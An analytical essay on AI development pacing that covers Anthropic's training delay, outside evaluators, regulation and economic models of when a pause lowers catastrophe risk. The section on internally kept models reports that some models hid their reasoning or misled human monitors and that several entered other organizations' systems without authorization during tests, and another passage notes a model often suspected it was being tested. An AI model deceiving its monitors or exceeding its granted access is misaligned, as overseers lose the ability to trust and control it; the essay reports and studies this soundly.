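Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company also decides when its safety work is good enough. One skeptic on social media suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint.

Some evidence counts against that suspicion. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on October 26, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month and said it chose to delay to protect its models from theft. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, and even Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something.

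An embedded evaluator with access to the computing records should be able to see when a large training run starts, because it occupies many chips for weeks. The 14-day rule would be harder to enforce because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. For example, a study of how models learn to reason might serve both safety and capabilities research.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned far less than the employees beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earned as much, the money might come from people invested in its success. He thinks the arrangement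 would resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's false accounts.

Both sides can cite METR's November investigation, because METR published a conclusion that was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, but Anthropic could remove the evidence behind it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had complete freedom to reach its conclusions. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a government inspector bound to secrecy.

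Amodei now asks for a legal requirement, which would address Karpf's point about banks. The requirement alone would not settle who pays the evaluators or where they work next.

### Product launches and the stock-market listing

Anthropic kept releasing models while it called for a slowdown, and it became a public company between the two essays.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay |
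| September 22 | Release of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 26 | Prospectus discloses the training delay |
| November 9 | Release of Claude Fable 5.2 and, to approved organizations, Mythos 5.2 |
| November 19 | Stock-market listing, which raised $81.3 billion |
| November 30 | "Part 2" |

Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public." David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's science and technology advisory council, argued that if Amodei really thinks AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

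Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, responded to the complaint about new models by saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The distinction is reasonable if each new model is safer than the one it replaces. NDTV's *Anthropic Launches New Version Of Its Claude Amid Global AI Slowdown Calls* says Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to break its rules about 85% less often than Opus 5. However, the model often suspected it was being tested.

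Amodei replies to Sacks that leaving the field would hand it to less careful companies and authoritarian governments. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He has not said what evidence would convince him, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company is close to that conclusion.

Anthropic did not obviously lose investors' support over the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of "Part 2," according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. By comparison, the companies in Hendricks and Singhal's study lost about 5% of their value when they announced a late product. But MSCI was also adding Anthropic's stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

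Anthropic had gone further earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos models. Amodei says that decision probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. The training delay may also set Anthropic back, but customers will not notice until the next model arrives late, and the delay did not interfere with any launch before the listing.

### Who would write the rules

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told AI companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, argued that rules only large companies can afford would protect those companies from competition. Rivals that agree to limit what they produce may also break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

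Dario Amodei would apply the rules only to the largest developers. A framework that Anthropic published in June covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most startups would be exempt. A startup that grew into a serious rival would have to comply, but by then it could afford to.

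Le Pogam's other criticism is harder to answer. He says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Anthropic's experience in June, when the government used a secret order to force it to withdraw two models, is a reason to take this seriously. That order lacked published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal, all of which a law could require.

Karpf worries instead that the industry would design a weak regulator. He says Anthropic supports only rules that give it an advantage, such as tests it already performs. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI similarly said that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, regardless of what Amodei writes. Anthropic's draft bill, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws.

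In "Part 2," by contrast, Amodei writes that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lawmakers can hold Anthropic to both positions when they see its next draft. They could also let its competitors, critics and outside experts shape the rules, because a proposal can be useful even if it suits the company that made it.

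### The danger of models kept inside a company

A model can cause harm even if its developer does not release it. Staff may use it to write code and run experiments, it may act without permission, or someone may steal it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work, and had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had entered other organizations' systems without authorization during cybersecurity tests.

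Citing more than two dozen sources, Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training.

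Two dozen people cannot show what thousands of employees believe, and those with serious doubts may be the most willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases.

An internal-only policy would also remove some of the pressure to find faults. The public could not report them the way users reported GPT-4o's flattery. Governments would also know less about what AI can do. Meanwhile, the company could use the model to build a stronger one. METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic came largely from unreleased models, so an outsider who followed only public releases could have missed it.

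Delaying pretraining avoids these dangers while the delay lasts, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. Anthropic's training delay therefore protects more than its hold on releases, at least for that model. Amodei's proposed law would likewise require risk assessments before training and internal use. The 14-day wait deals with only one danger, since a model can still escape its restrictions while doing safety research.

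### Critics who want more than a slowdown

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before the first essay. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). On this view, a company that keeps building stronger models has accepted the main danger, and a delay of a few weeks hardly changes that danger.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators but thinks companies could satisfy all three on paper. A developer could write a reassuring report, and nobody has specified what result would force it to stop. He adds that evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic promised, because the company also wants to protect its trade secrets.

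He also questions Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks very small. Careful work may be enough for today's models, whose faults engineers can often find and contain. But if a much more capable model could deceive its monitors, the same care might fail without anyone noticing. Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would know in time to stop.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable," mainly because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first. That is a good argument against stopping only American companies, but it does not apply to a pause that China also joined and that each side could verify. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support such a pause. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that people can build it safely, still count against an indefinite pause, but less so against one that ends when developers can show that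 their methods work.

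## How to calculate what a month of delay is worth

A delay makes AI safer only if developers use the time to learn something that protects people later. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this idea into a calculation by modeling one AI lab during a period of very fast progress. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

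Unlike the release-date formula for software, Gan's calculation also counts the harm that a model can do while its developers are still studying it.

### Hazard and safety knowledge

A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe threatens to happen, per month, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is

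P = 1 − e^(−H),

or about 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose behavior nobody yet knows. Similarly, a mountaineer faces some danger on each day spent high up and some on each stretch of the climb. If h is the state hazard, k the step hazard per unit of capability and v the speed of progress, the total hazard in a month is

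(h + kv)·e^(−S).

S is safety knowledge, meaning what researchers have learned about aligning, inspecting and testing models. Raising S by 0.69 halves every later hazard.

Slower progress is therefore not safer in itself, because the lab takes the same steps but spends more months with dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk. If limits on research stretch development to 30 months and safety researchers learn nothing, the risk rises to about 80%.

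### The rule for one more month

Suppose the lab stops advancing for a month. Let w be the hazard of the model it already has, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and m the safety knowledge it gains in the month. The pause adds about w. It also multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m), which is close to 1 − m when m is small, so it removes about mA. A month's wait lowers the risk if

mA > w.

In words, the learning rate times the danger still ahead must exceed the danger of the month itself. In a longer pause the hazard of waiting falls as knowledge grows, so a pause of δ months changes the cumulative hazard by

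(1 − e^(−mδ))·(w/m − A).

This is negative, meaning that the pause helps, under the same condition.

At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386, w is 0.00235 and m is 0.0861, so a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Waiting initially removes 0.119 of hazard per month and adds 0.002. A 12-month pause multiplies the later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356, cutting it from 1.386 to 0.493. The wait itself adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

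Both the 40% and the 75%, however, are guesses from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group. The group guessed that a system of risk limits could reduce the danger to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and chose the learning rate that would produce the same result. The example shows what someone who accepts both guesses must believe about safety research, not how well such research works.

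If researchers learn nothing during the pause, m is zero and the pause only adds danger. Twelve months at a monthly hazard of 0.00235 raise the cumulative hazard by 0.028 and the risk from 75% to 75.7%. But the early model is so much less dangerous than its successors that very little learning is enough to justify waiting. The break-even rate of learning is w/A, or 0.0017 a month, about a fiftieth of the rate Gan uses.

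These figures assume that the lab has no more computing power after the pause than before it. If its computing power keeps doubling every six months, an otherwise useless 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the lab then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This is a weak argument for pausing because it fails if faster progress makes each step more dangerous, which is why some people fear a sudden leap when a pause ends.

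### When the starting risk is lower

When the starting risk is lower, A and w shrink together, so the pause still reduces the risk, but by fewer percentage points. The table applies the same 12-month pause and learning rate to four starting risks.

| Risk at full speed | Risk after the pause | Reduction per month of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 2.9 points |
| 25% | 10% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.5 points |
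| 5% | 1.9% | 0.3 points |

Those reductions have to be worth more than the benefits that people lose by waiting. Gan reports the two separately, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs them against each other. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book drew the distinction between state and step risks, counts only people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligent AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch such an AI now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as

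(1 − x)·1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below 97%.

The threshold is so high because it compares releasing the AI with never releasing it. When people can also wait, a much smaller risk justifies a delay. Bostrom's models treat the 40 years of remaining life as a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so each person has a 2.5% chance of missing the benefits if the release is delayed by a year. With Gan's learning rate, and assuming that loss of control would kill everyone, a 12-month pause is worthwhile if the starting risk is above about 4%. If research were half as productive, the threshold would be about 6%.

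The 1-in-40 figure is also too high for a single year. About 170,000 people die each day, or less than 1% of the world's population each year. With that death rate and Gan's learning rate, the threshold falls to about 1%. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) likewise found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Bostrom's choice of whom to count matters more than these details. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). If future generations count, a catastrophe does far more harm than a few years of delay, and even a small reduction in risk can justify a long wait. Bostrom made that argument himself in 2003 but leaves it out of the 2026 paper, which he says does not by itself support any particular policy.

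### Promising both safety and speed

Governments may want to guarantee both a cap on the danger in any month and a limit on how far development falls behind. The limit on delay matters because a rival could overtake a lab that waits too long. Gan sets the cap at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and the limit on delay at 12 months. Whether a lab can meet both limits depends on how productive its safety research is.

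1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap.
2. The lab therefore needs S to reach at least ln 57, or 4.05, before it finishes.
3. If it put all its computing power into safety, it would learn 2.74 times as fast as usual, gaining 0.236 a month. Reaching 4.05 would take 17.2 months.
4. Development may last 30 months, the 18 it takes at full speed plus 12 of delay.
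5. If research is less productive than 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, even 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too little.

Below 0.57, no plan can keep both promises. Above 0.57, a plan may still fail because the lab also needs computing power to build the models. Gan finds a plan that works at 0.69 and above. Under this plan, the lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so work that once took half of it takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety. Nobody knows whether any plan works between 0.57 and 0.69.

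Customers receive nothing for 30 months under that plan. The table compares it with two other versions. The last column assumes a productivity of 1, the fitted value.

| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
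| A year of safety work, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% to safety | 1 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

The five-year losses look small because the lab's services grow so quickly that the first two years make up only about 7% of the five-year total. A company with no customers for 30 months would still have to pay its staff and suppliers, and Gan does not model where the money would come from. The first plan loses more because the regulator doesn't know how productive research is. With good evidence that productivity is at least 1, a regulator could choose the third plan and avoid about two thirds of the five-year loss.

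The cap can also backfire. If research is only a quarter as productive as expected, a lab that obeys the cap by slowing down finishes 52 months late. When Gan adjusts the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75% risk, this delay raises the total risk by 20 percentage points, because the small monthly risk lasts for many more months. Even a lab that finishes within 30 months could run a total risk of up to 77% without exceeding the cap, so a regulator who cares about total risk should limit that as well.

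### When a later pause is better

In the basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the beginning. A month's pause is worth less as models grow stronger, because pausing itself becomes more dangerous and less future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. After month 15.9 of the 18, another month of waiting at the usual rate of learning does more harm than good.

A later pause could be better because stronger models may make safety research more productive and lessons from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves the computing power used for capability research to safety research.

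| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, starting at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

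Waiting helps noticeably only when both are true, and then by only three points. Starting too early does fairly little harm in this model, while a lab that starts too late has already taken much of the risk.

The AI Futures Project argues for slowing down late, when smarter AI can help with alignment and haste is most dangerous. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that safety work goes fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for some months or a few years before full use.

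The disagreement is mostly about how much researchers can learn from weaker models. Amodei's comparison of early models to bacteria supports pausing later for alignment research, but not for security work, because security work protects later models too. A company could reasonably do its security work early and save some of its time for studying stronger models.

A late pause is also harder to time. Suppose productivity triples, half of early knowledge is lost, and a regulator caps the hazard at 0.15 a month. To meet both conditions, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Any earlier, and the lab would not learn enough to protect the final models. Any later, and it would already have broken the cap. Few regulators could expect to identify a ten-week window in advance, especially when they are unsure how fast AI is improving.

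Bostrom also finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an earlier launch. If progress is fast, the risk becomes acceptable within months. If research removes only 0.5% of the remaining risk each month, even a 25% starting risk would not justify a delay under his 1-in-40 death rate, because more people would die waiting than the research would be expected to save. The longest delays make sense when progress falls between these extremes.

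### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Gan assumes that the lab knows how dangerous each model is but not how well safety research will work. Other economists treat the danger itself as uncertain. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a new technology's harms over time, and conclude that society should adopt it gradually. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo add that people also learn by using the technology and cannot reverse its spread.

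An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a technology will last ten years and has a 20% chance of being harmful. When everyone uses it, the yearly benefit is 10 if it is safe and the yearly harm is 30 if it is not, and nobody who adopts it can stop using it.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Everyone adopts it now | 20 |
| Everyone waits a year, and the year reveals whether it is safe | 72 |
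| Everyone waits a year but learns nothing, then adopts it | 18 |
| 5% adopt it now, which reveals whether it is safe within a year | 69 |

A complete wait is best if time alone reveals the harm. If only use reveals it, waiting is worse than adopting at once, and a small trial is much better than either. The trial scores slightly less than an informative wait because, if the technology is harmful, the first 5% are stuck with it for ten years.

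Most AI releases involve both kinds of learning. OpenAI didn't need users to build a test for flattery, but it learned how many people wanted personal advice from ChatGPT only from their use of it. A small trial of an open-weight model is hardly possible, so learning before release is more valuable.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how widely a firm can use or develop a technology by each date. The regulator raises the cap after good news and holds it steady after bad news, following the path that would be best for society given what the public knows. The firm may know more, but it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does, so it tolerates more risk. If such a firm goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something that should worry everyone, and the regulator has no reason to hurry it.

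Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other kind of rule gives society a better worst-case result than a speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it wants to take within their assumptions. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. A fixed pause can lose its justification as soon as new evidence arrives. However, the proof does not establish how high the limit should be, and it assumes the regulator can enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight, the six-month pause proposed in 2023 was premature.

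In Bostrom's version with safety tests, the launch date also depends on the test results instead of being fixed. The developer launches sooner if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. The tests cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the decision because they help identify the riskiest systems.

### How far to trust the numbers

The AI Futures Project offered its figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk, including surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10% and a forecast by the group Samotsvety that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. These estimates may cover different events, and different periods from Gan's 18 months, so they can't be compared directly with the 75%,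 but they do show how little agreement there is.

The 0.57 threshold stays the same when Gan reruns the scenario with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, but only because Gan tightens the cap in proportion to the risk. With the original cap, a less dangerous set of models would need less safety knowledge, so a lab could keep both promises even if its research were less productive.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. A lab can count the flaws it repairs or the jailbreaks it blocks, but it can't yet say whether a month's work removed 8% of the danger of losing control, or 0.1%. Outside assessors would have the same problem enforcing a monthly cap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. The rule is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree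 than for choosing a date. Someone who opposes a pause may think that the danger ahead is small, that research is unproductive or that the lost benefits are large, and each view calls for different evidence.

### Applying the rule to one release

Gan's lab decides how fast to build stronger models, not when to sell a finished one. The rule can still guide a release if A is the total harm the model would do after release and m is the share of that harm that another month of work would prevent. If the expected harm is $100 million and a month of work prevents 5% of it, waiting is worthwhile as long as the month costs the company, its users and everyone else less than $5 million in total. If the company repeats old tests and prevents only 0.1%, the month is worth $100,000.

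However, delaying a release does less to prevent the loss of control that Gan models, because the state hazard continues while the company uses the model internally, and the next step may come just as soon. To reduce that danger, the company would also have to limit its own use of the model or delay training the next one.

The value of a delay also depends on how long the work done during it stays useful. If a company spends a month fixing a harmful behavior in one model, A includes only the harm from that model. If it spends the month building a test that catches the behavior in every later model, A includes the harm from all of them, and a longer delay may be worthwhile.
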